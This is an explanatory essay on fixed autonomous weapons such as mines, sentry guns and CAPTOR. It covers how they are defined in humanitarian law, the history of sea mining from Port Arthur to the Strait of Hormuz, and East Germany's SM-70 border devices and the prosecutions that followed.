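# Sentry guns, mines and other fixed autonomous weapons: what they do and why they are often overlooked

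## What makes a fixed weapon autonomous

Fixed autonomous weapons stay in place and, once active, attack without a person choosing the target or the moment. Armies have used such weapons for decades. Land mines and sea mines are the oldest. Newer ones include some automated gun stations on borders, and the radar-directed guns and missile batteries that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA, counts defensive systems as the most common weapons with autonomous functions, and its examples include anti-vehicle mines, anti-personnel mines, missile defences and sentry systems.

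No treaty defines an autonomous weapon. The most useful definition for fixed weapons comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person still activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals from the surroundings, and it attacks when the readings fit a "target profile", a generalised pattern such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle.

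Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises new weapons, broke the process into three steps in a 2019 discussion paper. A sensor produces data, an analysis checks the data against a target profile, and if they match, the weapon applies force. Even a crude land mine goes through all three steps. Its pressure plate is the sensor, and a spring does the analysis by giving way only above a certain weight, which Moyes puts at ten kilograms for a typical anti-personnel mine. The explosion is the force. A missile-defence battery goes through the same steps with a radar and a computer. The ICRC and UNODA both hold that an autonomous weapon need not contain artificial intelligence, and the ICRC adds that it can be technically rudimentary.

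Moyes also contrasts firing a shell with activating an autonomous weapon. A gunner aims a shell at a "where and when" because she believes the enemy is at that spot at that moment. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon aims at a "what" and leaves the place and time to the sensors. The user of a fixed weapon does know roughly where the attack will happen, and with a buried mine knows it to the metre, but doesn't know who will come or when.

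The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. It also excludes software that advises a person who then decides.

### Four arrangements between person and weapon

With a remote-detonated mine (also called command-detonated), a soldier watches a track from a distance, sees a vehicle, judges that it belongs to the enemy and presses the switch. The mine senses nothing and is not autonomous.

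A sentry gun that requires human confirmation searches for targets itself. It sits on a fixed mount with a camera and software that picks out moving figures. When it finds a person, it keeps the barrel on him and marks him on a screen in a control room, but it does not fire until an operator approves that particular shot. This falls outside the ICRC's definition too, since a person decides whether to fire after the machine detects a target. However, an operator who approves every mark within a second exercises very little judgment.

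Unlike a weapon that needs confirmation, an operator-supervised weapon fires unless the operator stops it. The usual example is a close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they hit. Once the operator switches it on, the gun finds, tracks and fires at missiles by itself while the operator watches and can break off the attack. The ICRC counts supervised weapons as autonomous, and so does the American government, whose definition, as quoted in the University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems*, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

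An unattended weapon, such as a victim-activated mine, has no one watching it. The person or vehicle that the mine harms sets it off, and whoever laid it may be a hundred kilometres away or dead. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and many of these weapons are fixed in place, but armies have been far less careful with mines.

These labels describe how a weapon is used, and the same hardware can fit several of them. Some weapons have an autonomous mode alongside others, so changing a setting can turn a gun that needs human confirmation into one that needs only a supervisor. Supervision can also become a formality because, as the ICRC points out, a weapon may select and strike a target too quickly for anyone to intervene.

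### Four questions to ask of any such weapon

The arrangement covers who is involved, but what a weapon will do in practice depends on what it senses, what makes it fire, who can stop it, and where and for how long it is active.

A weapon can distinguish between targets only by what its sensors detect. A pressure plate detects only weight, so however well it is built, it cannot recognize a uniform, a rifle or a white flag.

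A fixed autonomous weapon fires when something fits its target profile, provided any necessary switch or timer is on. Moyes distinguishes the things the designer wanted to hit from the things that fit the profile, and the two sets are seldom the same. An anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but its profile, "more than ten kilograms", also fits children, farm animals and cars. A weapon that responds to the sound of one particular enemy ship has a much narrower profile, so few other things will set it off. However, a narrow profile can miss the real target when its signal is slightly distorted. A broad profile misses fewer targets but hits more of the wrong things, so the user has to compensate by controlling who can get near the weapon.

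Whether anyone can stop the weapon depends on whether someone is watching, whether there is a link to it, and whether there is time to act. Where no one can intervene, the ICRC wants the weapon to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with self-deactivation as a backup. A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set time, while a self-deactivating mine becomes inert when a part such as the battery runs out. The ICRC adds that such a mechanism does not by itself fulfil the user's duty to take precautions.

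Moyes observes that an unintended result becomes more likely the longer a weapon is active and the more different things it encounters. A ship's gun left in autonomous mode for twenty minutes on an empty sea will encounter almost nothing its crew doesn't expect. But everyone who lives in a village may pass a mine laid beside its path, both during a war and after it. The mine stays in one place, which soldiers could have fenced off, so the greater risk comes from how long it remains active.

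### The legal terms

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its principle of distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

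A fixed weapon may wait a long time before it fires, and the legal status of its targets can change in the meantime. A tank is a military objective by nature and remains one, but a hotel with troops in it is an objective only by use and stops being one when they leave. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objectives by nature. Targeting people is even harder to do lawfully, because an attacker must spare a soldier who surrenders or is unconscious from a wound, and a person's status can change in seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

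Someone has to make these judgements, but nobody is present when an unattended weapon fires. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, and that this person must assess in advance every strike that could follow, whoever triggers it, across the whole area and period of activity. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but land mines offer a precedent. The 1996 mines protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons, applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

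An anti-personnel mine is designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and an anti-vehicle mine from that of a vehicle. Moyes says the practical differences are the charge, which is larger in an anti-vehicle mine, and the profile, which he illustrates with a threshold of 150 kilograms. A person on foot will not normally set off an anti-vehicle mine, but a tractor or a bus can. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines for its member states but does not ban anti-vehicle mines.

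### Does a tripwire select anything?

The ICRC is clear that victim-activated mines are autonomous weapons under its definition, because they detect a person or object and explode without human intervention. It calls them "rudimentary" and "unsophisticated."

Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, does not count the simplest mines as autonomous. In *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024), he argues that a tripwire mine is either off or on and cannot tell a soldier from a farmer because it does not select targets. It therefore lacks autonomy in the function that matters. He treats anti-tank mines with sensors differently, using the example of PARM, a German mine of Cold War design that is placed beside a route and fires a warhead into the side of a passing tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable in which the amount of light changes under pressure. A car can cross the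 cable safely, but a tank presses hard enough to fire the mine. Sauer considers this a crude form of selection.

Sauer's line between PARM and a tripwire is hard to hold, although nobody would ordinarily say that a mousetrap selects mice, and "whatever pulls the wire" is a very thin description of a target. Moyes treats the tripwire as a sensor like any other, with a profile that consists of a pulling force. The difficulty is plainer with pressure-activated anti-personnel mines, which explode only under a heavy enough load, as PARM does at a higher threshold. Sauer concedes that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might set PARM off, and he ends by calling its sensor a "tripwire-style cable". His argument shows only that PARM sorts better than a tripwire does. Bad sorting is an excellent reason to ban a weapon, but it does not show that a person chose the target.

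Whether a fixed weapon counts as autonomous depends mainly on what it means to "select" a target. Sauer takes it to mean that the machine distinguishes targets from other things. The ICRC takes it to mean that no human chooses the victim, so a mousetrap counts as autonomous. The ICRC's reading is more useful here because the worry about autonomous weapons is largely that no human makes that choice.

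Others set a stricter test for autonomy. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that a weapon hunting for a preset signal, such as a radar signature, does not select its target either, because a human did so by programming the signal. The article calls such a weapon automatic and doubts that any state would call sea mines or rocket-defence systems autonomous. If that is right, Sauer's anti-tank mine is excluded along with the tripwire, as is nearly every fixed weapon in service. Government experts in the UN talks have leaned the other way. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft, describes weapons able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The experts provisionally agreed that a weapon can still fit this description if a human set the target's parameters. They also left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later,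 without saying which.

If mines count as autonomous weapons, the world has more than a century of experience with such weapons, including their effect on civilians. The ICRC draws on this experience, noting that states restricted land mines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996, found that this did too little and, for the most part, banned anti-personnel mines a year later. The ICRC also recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because current practice is to use autonomous weapons against objects, so states could act before anyone develops anti-personnel ones. Counting mines as autonomous weapons weakens that argument, because armies developed anti-personnel mines long ago.

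How fixed weapons are classified would also determine which states a new treaty affects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to outlaw autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is almost word for word the Ottawa Convention's description of an anti-personnel mine. A state outside that convention that accepted the new clause would be giving up its anti-personnel mines, unless the treaty exempted them. Moyes suspected in 2019 that some governments resisted a wide definition because it might cover weapons they already owned. The new rules would also affect anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC would require every permitted autonomous weapon to have a limited period of activity and, where no one can supervise it, a way to destroy or neutralise itself. A plain pressure mine that stays live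 until something drives over it would meet neither requirement. On Sauer's view, one could argue that such a mine is only off or on, and that the rules do not cover it.

No binding text will settle the question for now. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that on 4 September 2026 the group had adopted by consensus a report that characterizes lethal autonomous weapons. The conference did not agree in November on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

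## Sea mines, from the 1907 Hague rules to the torpedo-firing CAPTOR

Sea mines were the first weapons that navies used in large numbers to attack with nobody present. The oldest common kind is the contact mine, a buoyant case of explosive chained to an anchor so that it floats out of sight below the surface. It explodes when a hull strikes it. Its sensor detects only the impact, so a battleship, a ferry and a fishing junk all fit the target profile.

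Some early sea mines left the decision to fire to a person. In 1906 the US Army defended American harbours partly with anchored, remote-detonated mines, then called observation mines. Other mines in the same defences fired on contact, and regulations put pilots in charge of neutral and American ships crossing the area, according to letters in the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906).

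### The mines off Port Arthur

After going to war in 1904, Russia and Japan together laid some 3,000 to 5,000 contact mines in and around the harbour entrance of Port Arthur, a Russian naval base on the Chinese coast. According to a US Navy memorandum among the same letters, the mines' chains rusted or wore through with the movement of the water, especially in winter storms, and the mines drifted off. If a chain broke near the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather. If the chain broke near the seabed, its weight pulled the mine under, and the mine drifted unseen. Ships reported 100 to 150 of these mines to harbour masters on the China coast, a small fraction of those adrift.

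The memorandum lists nineteen ships that drifting mines destroyed off China between 1904 and 1906. Twelve were Chinese, British, German or American, from countries that took no part in the war, and at least three sank after it had ended. In September 1905 an American squadron passed about five miles off the Shantung promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course hit a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing sixteen people. China told the Hague peace conference in 1907 that mines from the war had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors, according to The Press' *The Peace Conference* (1907), a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper. China was arguing for restrictions at the time, but the figure is plausible, because a lost fishing junk would seldom have reached an American list of ships.

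At the urging of the Paris chamber of commerce, France asked the United States in August 1906 to support an international agreement on sea mines. Truman Newberry, the acting navy secretary, opposed a complete ban because mines protected a long coastline cheaply. But he also saw that holding whoever laid a mine responsible for the damage would not work, given "the impossibility of fixing the responsibility in any particular case". Nobody could tell whose mine had sunk a given ship. Critics of autonomous weapons now raise a similar objection, though they usually worry about which person to blame, while Newberry's difficulty was identifying the country. He proposed that navies build mines that become harmless when they break loose, which he was certain they could do.

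### The Hague rules and their gaps

The conference adopted much of that remedy in its *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). The convention requires an anchored contact mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks from its mooring. Newberry had wanted to ban unanchored contact mines outright, but the convention allows them if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

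Those who lay mines must also take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must tell shipowners and governments where the danger lies. A neutral state that mines its own coast must give advance notice. When the war ends, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines, and must tell its former enemy where it anchored mines off that enemy's coast.

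These are recognisably rules for an unattended autonomous weapon. They limit how long it stays dangerous, require a mechanism for when control fails and require warnings for people who might run into it. The ICRC now wants similar limits on all autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise. But the convention does not require a mine to distinguish a warship from a passenger ship, which no contact mine of 1907 could have done.

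The convention also has large gaps. It forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy can avoid this ban by claiming a second purpose. A navy must announce an unwatched minefield only "as soon as military exigencies permit", and it judges for itself when that is. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised to convert them as soon as possible, with no deadline.

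The worst gap is in Article 7, under which the convention binds its parties only if every country fighting in the war is a party, so it has not strictly applied in any of the major wars since 1907. Russia, which had laid many of the mines off Port Arthur, is not among the signatories in the American proclamation of the treaty, the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). *The Naval Minefield of Customary International Humanitarian Law*, a law article, reports that only 27 countries ever ratified the convention. It also counts 24 episodes of naval mining since the Second World War and more than fifty countries with mines in stock.

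Courts and lawyers have partly filled the gap with customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary law by mining Nicaragua's harbours without giving notice, according to the Just Security article *Mined and Blockaded*. The duty to warn shipping therefore no longer depends on whether a state has ratified the convention.

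### Influence mines, ship counters and arming delays

The convention covers only contact mines, and navies soon had other kinds. An influence mine fires without being touched, when its sensors detect the effects of a passing ship. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, and a moving hull lowers the water pressure beneath it. Germany used magnetic mines against British shipping from 1939. Many influence mines lie on the seabed without a chain, so they cannot break loose and drift, which was the danger that most worried the delegates in 1907.

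An influence mine can also have a narrower target profile than a contact mine. Its designers can require a signal of a certain strength, or two kinds of signal at once, so that a fishing boat does not set off a mine meant for a large warship. But a tanker and a naval supply ship of the same size may differ very little in magnetism, sound or pressure. The sensors also cannot detect what a merchant ship is carrying or for whom, which usually determines whether attacking it is lawful.

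Two other devices affect when the mine fires. A ship counter lets a set number of ships that fit the profile pass before the mine explodes under the next one. Navies use counters to frustrate minesweeping, since a channel that several ships have crossed safely may still be deadly. An arming delay keeps the mine inert for a set time after laying, which gives the crew laying it time to leave. It could also give neutral ships time to leave if they were warned. Neither device makes the mine better at distinguishing warships from other ships, so it may still explode under a ferry.

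### CAPTOR

The American Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", had a far more specific target: submarines. It entered service in 1979 and was the US Navy's principal anti-submarine mine, according to Military Periscope, a defence reference service. Each mine consisted of an anchor and a container, which held a Mk 46 homing torpedo, a device for analysing threats and a library of acoustic signatures, the characteristic sounds of particular vessels.

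An aircraft, submarine or ship laid the mine in deep water, usually in a row that formed a barrier. The torpedo's container floated upright at a preset depth, tethered to an anchor on the seabed. After an arming delay, the mine stayed dormant until its acoustic system detected a target. The torpedo then swam out of the container and pursued the target. VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 Captor Mine*, a page by veterans of a US Navy patrol squadron, describes the mine as designed to seek hostile submarines and ignore surface ships and friendly submarines.

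CAPTOR detected sound and fired when it classified the source as a hostile submarine. This required distinguishing submarines from surface ships, and hostile submarines from friendly ones. The first distinction mattered most for civilians, who almost never travel by submarine. A mine that reliably ignored surface ships would spare nearly all the people whom the mines off Port Arthur killed. The second distinction is harder because it depends on recordings collected beforehand. If a submarine was new, belonged to a neutral country, or sounded different after repairs, the mine had to either attack an unidentified target or let a possible enemy through. The published descriptions do not cover what it did in such cases, and they give no error rates. CAPTOR also has no known combat record, so its ability to sort targets is untested in war.

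Those descriptions include an arming delay but no link through which an operator could cancel an attack, and the mine played no further part once it had released the torpedo. The lack of a link matters more than it would with a contact mine, which explodes where it is. The crew that laid a CAPTOR knew where its anchor was, but the torpedo could strike well away from it.

CAPTOR does best on the last question, where and for how long a weapon is active. The navy designed it for barriers in the deep ocean, where little but military submarines would be moving far below the surface. This also limited where it could be used, and VP-4 Association mentions a modification under consideration that would have given it some use in coastal waters. However, a barrier could remain in place long after political circumstances changed, and a submarine that was hostile when the mines were laid might no longer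 be hostile when it arrived.

An enemy submarine, like a tank, is a military objective by nature, so CAPTOR would meet the ICRC's proposed limit on targets, though perhaps not the ICRC's limit on how long a weapon stays active. CAPTOR has left service, and Military Periscope lists it as a historical record. In the early 2020s the US Navy was developing a successor called Hammerhead, also a moored capsule that releases a homing torpedo. Uncrewed submarines could lay the capsule.

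### The Black Sea since 2022

The mines in recent wars have mostly been much cruder than CAPTOR. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other when drifting mines appeared in the Black Sea in 2022. BlackSeaNews' *У Чорному морі біля Одеси виявили дрейфуючу корабельну міну* reports that in July 2026 Ukraine's navy towed away and blew up a drifting anti-landing mine, a type meant for ships and boats bringing troops ashore, near Odesa. The navy explained that storms and currents tear anchored mines from their moorings, the same problem described in the memorandum of 1906. The Ukrainian news report *В Черном море у Одессы обезврежена дрейфующая мина* adds that mines have killed people on beaches.

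In October 2026, sailors were warned of an object resembling a drifting mine south of Cape Emine in Bulgaria, which is not at war, according to BlackSeaNews' *Біля узбережжя Болгарії виявили морську міну*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Pushed Russia's Fleet Back* (2026) describes how Ukraine and its NATO partners have been practising mine clearance with uncrewed craft. The 1907 Hague convention's rule that a mine must become harmless when it breaks loose would address this danger, but under Article 7 it does not apply to the war between Russia and Ukraine because Russia is not a party to the convention.

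### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

American officials said that Iran loaded mines onto vessels in the Gulf in June 2025, but there is no good evidence that it laid any that year. Iran did lay mines in 2026, after Israel and the United States attacked it in late February. By 11 March it had laid about a dozen in the Strait of Hormuz, according to two sources in Reuters' *Iran has laid about a dozen mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Before the war, nearly a fifth of the world's crude oil passed through the strait. American intelligence identified two types of mine, including the Mahan 3, a 300-kilogram moored mine with acoustic sensors, according to The Maritime Executive's *Floating and Bottom Mines Detected in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran laid more mines in April, according to Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026).

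Most of these details come from officials of a country at war with Iran. But Iran's Revolutionary Guards also warned ships about mines, and American forces spent months clearing them. There is little doubt that Iran laid some, though the number is much less certain.

Iran apparently laid the mines as carelessly as any were laid off Port Arthur. Just Security cites American officials who said that small boats worked in the dark without mapping the mines, and that some mines drifted away. The article argues that Iran broke the Hague rules on precautions, notice and removal. That reading of the treaty is shaky, because the convention covers only contact mines and the Mahan 3 has acoustic sensors. The argument is stronger under customary law, particularly on notice, because it is hard to give accurate notice of a minefield without knowing where the mines are.

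The mines may have been meant more to steer ships than to sink them. The US Navy's top officer said that Iran wanted to push traffic into lanes near its own shore, where it could control ships and charge tolls (Schuler, 2026, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*). Mines suit this purpose because they can work without exploding. Perry (2026) argues in *How Iran Can Stop Shipping With Mines* that reports of mines are often enough to disrupt shipping. The fear has a basis, since in 1988 an Iranian mine broke the keel of the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* and nearly sank it, according to Just Security.

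In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, announced that divers and aircraft had cleared the established shipping lanes. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes, according to *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026). The lanes may not stay clear, since Iran has sea mines that it can launch by rocket, according to *US cleared Hormuz mines* (Stephen, 2026).

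By the autumn there was a dispute over whether mines were hitting ships at all. Earlier in the war the Guards had announced their own attacks on tankers. Later they began to report that ships had strayed onto unauthorised routes and hit mines, but a British agency that tracks incidents at sea recorded unknown projectiles in several of these cases, according to MarineLink's *Four Oil Tankers Struck by Hormuz Explosions* (2026). In *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*, Stickings and Watkins (2026) reported that naval experts also doubted Iran's almost daily claims. The Guards still said five tankers had struck mines on 1 December alone, according to Reuters' *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026).

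If the British reports are right, Iran has been using mines to avoid blame for attacks on ships. A missile strike is clearly someone's decision, but Iran can blame a mine strike on the captain for ignoring the warning. Newberry saw the difficulty of establishing responsibility for a mine as a reason to regulate mines, but that difficulty also helps a government that wants to hit ships without admitting it.

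## East Germany's automatic firing devices on the inner German border

From 1971 to 1984, East Germany used an autonomous weapon, the SM-70, against people trying to leave the country. Soldiers fixed this small directional mine to the fence on the border with West Germany, and it fired when someone touched a wire. West Germans called it a *Selbstschussanlage*, or self-firing installation. East Germany was not at war, and the people the mine killed were mostly unarmed civilians. German courts later convicted senior officials of homicide for some of these deaths, though none of the officials had been near the fence.

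About two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. In August 1961 the government closed the border, walled off West Berlin and reinforced the rest of the frontier, partly with land mines. Until 1989 an ordinary citizen below retirement age had almost no legal way out. Anyone who tried to cross without permission faced minefields, automatic firing devices and armed guards with orders to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them.

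### How the SM-70 worked

The device used an explosive charge to fire steel fragments from a funnel in one direction. Touching its signal wires released 80 fragments that could kill within ten metres, according to Aufarbeitungsbeauftragter Sachsen-Anhalt's *Die Stasi tötete Gartenschläger, weil er der Welt die Wahrheit zeigen wollte* (2026), a statement by the state commissioner for the legacy of the dictatorship. A chemical works at Kapen, near Dessau, was the only manufacturer. East Germany did not use the device at the Berlin Wall, and on the border fence it pointed into East German territory, according to Stasi Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*, a page from the archive of the secret police. This direction suggests that it was meant to stop people leaving East Germany rather than invaders from the West.

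The wire was the only sensor, so the target profile was anything that disturbed it. The device could not distinguish an adult from a child, or a fugitive from a border soldier doing repairs. The SM-70 was plainly autonomous under the ICRC's definition, though Sauer's argument about tripwires would exclude it. Unlike buried pressure mines, the devices could be turned off, and the Berlin Regional Court found that officers of the border troops could do this when they needed to.

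East Germany's leaders knew the SM-70 was deadly when they approved it. The best record is BGH (1994), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, which describes a meeting of senior defence officials on 4 December 1971. A paper for the meeting said that the fragments had enough energy to stop anyone trying to break through, and that 75 per cent of the game animals hit during trials had suffered fatal wounds. Heinz Kessler, then the army's chief of staff, asked whether the funnel could hold hard rubber balls instead, which would have been less deadly. Erich Honecker, the party leader, decided to go ahead with the SM-70 as planned.

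The National Defence Council, the small body of party and military leaders that set border policy, approved further installation in 1972, 1974, 1976 and 1977. A 1977 report to the council called the SM-70 the most effective element of the barrier. By 1983 there were about 60,000 SM-70s, according to Chronik der Mauer, an online history of the Berlin Wall.

### The dead and injured

Courts have established in detail how four men in their twenties died. Hans-Friedrich Franck set off an SM-70 in January 1973, reached West Germany and died in hospital the next day. Wolfgang Vogler set off three in July 1974. After twenty minutes, border soldiers dragged him away by the legs and put him on a lorry, which did not leave for about another twenty minutes. He reached a hospital almost two hours after the explosions and died the following day. Wolfgang Bothe died in May 1980, five weeks after he was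 hit, despite several operations. Frank Mater died at the fence in March 1984, more than five months after Honecker had announced that the devices would be removed.

These are only the SM-70 deaths for which prosecutors charged the leadership in this trial. *Bei Fluchtversuchen starben in der Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten* (Forschungskonsortium "Eiserner Vorhang", 2023), a summary of research by several German universities, gives the most careful count of deaths on the border. It lists 133 people who died trying to escape across the inner German border between 1949 and 1989, but doesn't separate deaths caused by the SM-70 from those caused by land mines and gunfire. The SM-70's toll must be well below 133, since the devices existed for only about a third of that period and guards shot many of the others. The consortium also lists five East German border soldiers who died in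 mine accidents.

Much higher death tolls are also cited, but they include deaths that the SM-70 did not cause. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths, and the 13 August Working Party, a private group, counted 938. There is also no reliable count of people injured by the SM-70, because the authorities deliberately kept its effects secret. According to the BGH, they did not tell hospital doctors what had caused the wounds and left the cause of death off death certificates.

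### Michael Gartenschläger

East Germany denied that the devices existed, and people in the West knew little about how they worked. Michael Gartenschläger set out to prove that they existed and show how they worked. East German police had arrested him as a teenager in August 1961 for agitation against the state. Prosecutors asked for the death penalty, but the court sentenced him to life in prison. West Germany bought his release in 1971, after almost ten years in custody.

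In late March 1976 he and some helpers set off an SM-70 from a safe distance as a test. On 30 March he took a complete one off the fence and gave it to the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, whose report made the official denials untenable. He took a second on 23 or 24 April; sources differ on the date. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, told the manufacturer to make changes at short notice to prevent further thefts, and prepared an ambush with the stated aim of "arrest or destruction of the perpetrators".

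Gartenschläger came back with two companions on the night of 30 April. According to the Aufarbeitungsbeauftragter Sachsen-Anhalt, a Stasi squad fired about 140 shots and killed him, but his companions escaped. A fortnight later, Thomson reported in *‘Death strip’ wins one-man war* that the West German government had called his attempt "an irresponsible risk" but condemned the killing.

The denials also meant that the government could not warn people who were thinking of crossing. The 1907 Hague rules on sea mines had at least required navies to warn shipping. East Germany continued to deny having the devices for five years while it installed more of them.

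### Why East Germany took them down

Honecker announced on 5 October 1983 that the firing devices would be dismantled. Soldiers had removed them by the end of 1984 and the land mines by 1 July 1985. Chronik der Mauer gives the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the reason. The convention took effect for East Germany on 2 December 1983, and its original mines protocol forbade directing mines against civilians.

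This cannot be the whole explanation. The CCW of 1980 applied to armed conflicts, so it did not strictly cover a border in peacetime, though East Germany would have been in an awkward position if it had joined a treaty against such mines while keeping 60,000 of them pointed at its own citizens. The timing of the internal decision also fits badly. On 1 July 1983 the defence minister proposed to the Defence Council that the army move the SM-70s from the front fence to positions further inside the country, which would not have satisfied a rule against attacking civilians.

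The minister gave practical reasons, which the BGH quotes from the record. The devices hung only 30 to 50 metres from the border, where Westerners could tamper with them. People who set one off could still get across, sometimes unhurt. Western observers could watch and document soldiers recovering the wounded and the dead. Honecker then said that the aim should be a border that needed no mines, and spoke of averting political damage.

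Many West Germans thought instead that East Germany had removed the devices in return for a loan of a billion marks, which the West German government guaranteed in the summer of 1983, when East Germany badly needed foreign currency. The council record as the court quotes it does not mention the loan, but the leaders may not have recorded such a bargain. The record supports the view that the SM-70 had become an embarrassment and did not work as well as the leaders had hoped, but it contains no objection to killing people at the border. The orders to the guards stayed the same until the Wall fell, and in February 1989 a guard shot dead the young East Berliner Chris Gueffroy as he tried to climb it.

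### Who killed the people at the fence?

In September 1993 the Berlin Regional Court sentenced Kessler, who had ended his career as defence minister, to seven and a half years in prison. Fritz Streletz, his deputy and the secretary of the Defence Council, received five and a half. The court convicted both men of inciting homicide and convicted Hans Albrecht, a regional party chief who sat on the council, of aiding it. The case covered seven deaths: four from the SM-70, one from a land mine and two from gunfire at the Berlin Wall.

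The defendants pleaded that East German law had permitted what they did. The State Borders Act of 1982 allowed guards to shoot to stop a serious crime, but only under certain conditions. A guard normally had to shout a warning or fire a warning shot first. He could not fire at someone who looked like a child, or where a bystander might be hurt, and he had to spare life if possible and help the wounded. The regional court pointed out that the act required a judgement of proportionality before anyone used a firearm, and that nobody makes that judgement when a mine goes off. All these conditions need somebody present who can see the person. The guns that South Korea and Israel later put on their borders have cameras and operators, but the SM-70 had only a wire to trigger it.

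On appeal in July 1994, the BGH found all three men guilty of intentional homicide as indirect perpetrators, people who commit a crime through others. It raised Albrecht's sentence to just over five years. The regional court had rejected this label because it thought others made the final decision, since a guard could choose not to shoot and an officer could have switched the mines off. The appeal judges answered that people at the top of an organisation can control a killing more fully than the person who carries it out, if they want the result and know that their subordinates will obey. They added that responsibility often increases with distance from the scene.

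The judges held that the unlawful acts took place well before anyone died. The soldiers acted unlawfully when they installed the devices, and the leaders acted by taking part in the decisions that led to the orders. In discussing incitement under East German law, the court added that it was enough for the leaders to know that the measures they had set in motion, including mine-laying, could kill fugitives, even if they did not know the place, the time or the victim. This is close to the ICRC's position that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must answer for the strikes that follow, although the German judges reached their conclusion through ordinary criminal law.

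The convictions were not very novel in holding people liable for a weapon that fired without anyone pulling a trigger. Someone who sets a lethal trap and leaves has always been liable for what it does. The dispute was over how far up the hierarchy that liability went. The doctrine also concerns people who act through other people, and nobody argued that the SM-70 was itself the agent through which the leaders killed.

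The case is less useful for addressing the harder concern that an autonomous weapon may do something its users neither wanted nor foresaw. The SM-70 did what its makers intended, and the minutes proved that the leaders knew it. If a border gun's software misidentified a farmer as an attacker, prosecutors would find it much harder to show that a minister meant to kill him. They might have to argue negligence instead.

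### The judgment in Strasbourg

Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the convictions in 1996. Kessler and Streletz then took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, as did Egon Krenz, the last communist leader of East Germany. A Berlin court had sentenced Krenz to six and a half years, but only for deaths by gunfire, so his conviction does not directly concern the SM-70. All three argued that Germany had punished them for acts that were not crimes at the time, which the European Convention on Human Rights forbids.

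In *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the East German leaders' complaint about their convictions. The court compared East German practice with the country's own constitution and statutes, which protected life and required proportionate force. It found that the mines and automatic-fire systems, given their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", flagrantly infringed those rights, as did the categorical orders to the guards. It held that a practice that emptied the written law of its content could not count as law. The leaders also could not claim that their convictions were unforeseeable, because they had largely created the gap between law and practice themselves.

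The court called the right to life the supreme value among human rights. It applied the convention's test that lethal force must be "absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence or making a lawful arrest. Killing people who only wanted to leave did not meet that test at all. A British member of the UN Human Rights Committee had made a similar point in July 1984, while East Germany was still removing the devices. He said that crossing a frontier was not a crime that could carry the death penalty, so killing someone for it with an automatic weapon was "simply a summary execution, without trial".

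This peacetime standard is much stricter than the law of war, which allows a soldier to attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat. A device that cannot detect whether anyone is in danger will hardly ever meet the peacetime standard. However, the judgment does not ban automatic weapons at borders. The court was deciding whether Germany had been entitled to convict these men, and it condemned the devices together with the orders to shoot. It did not have to consider a device that fires only at armed attackers.

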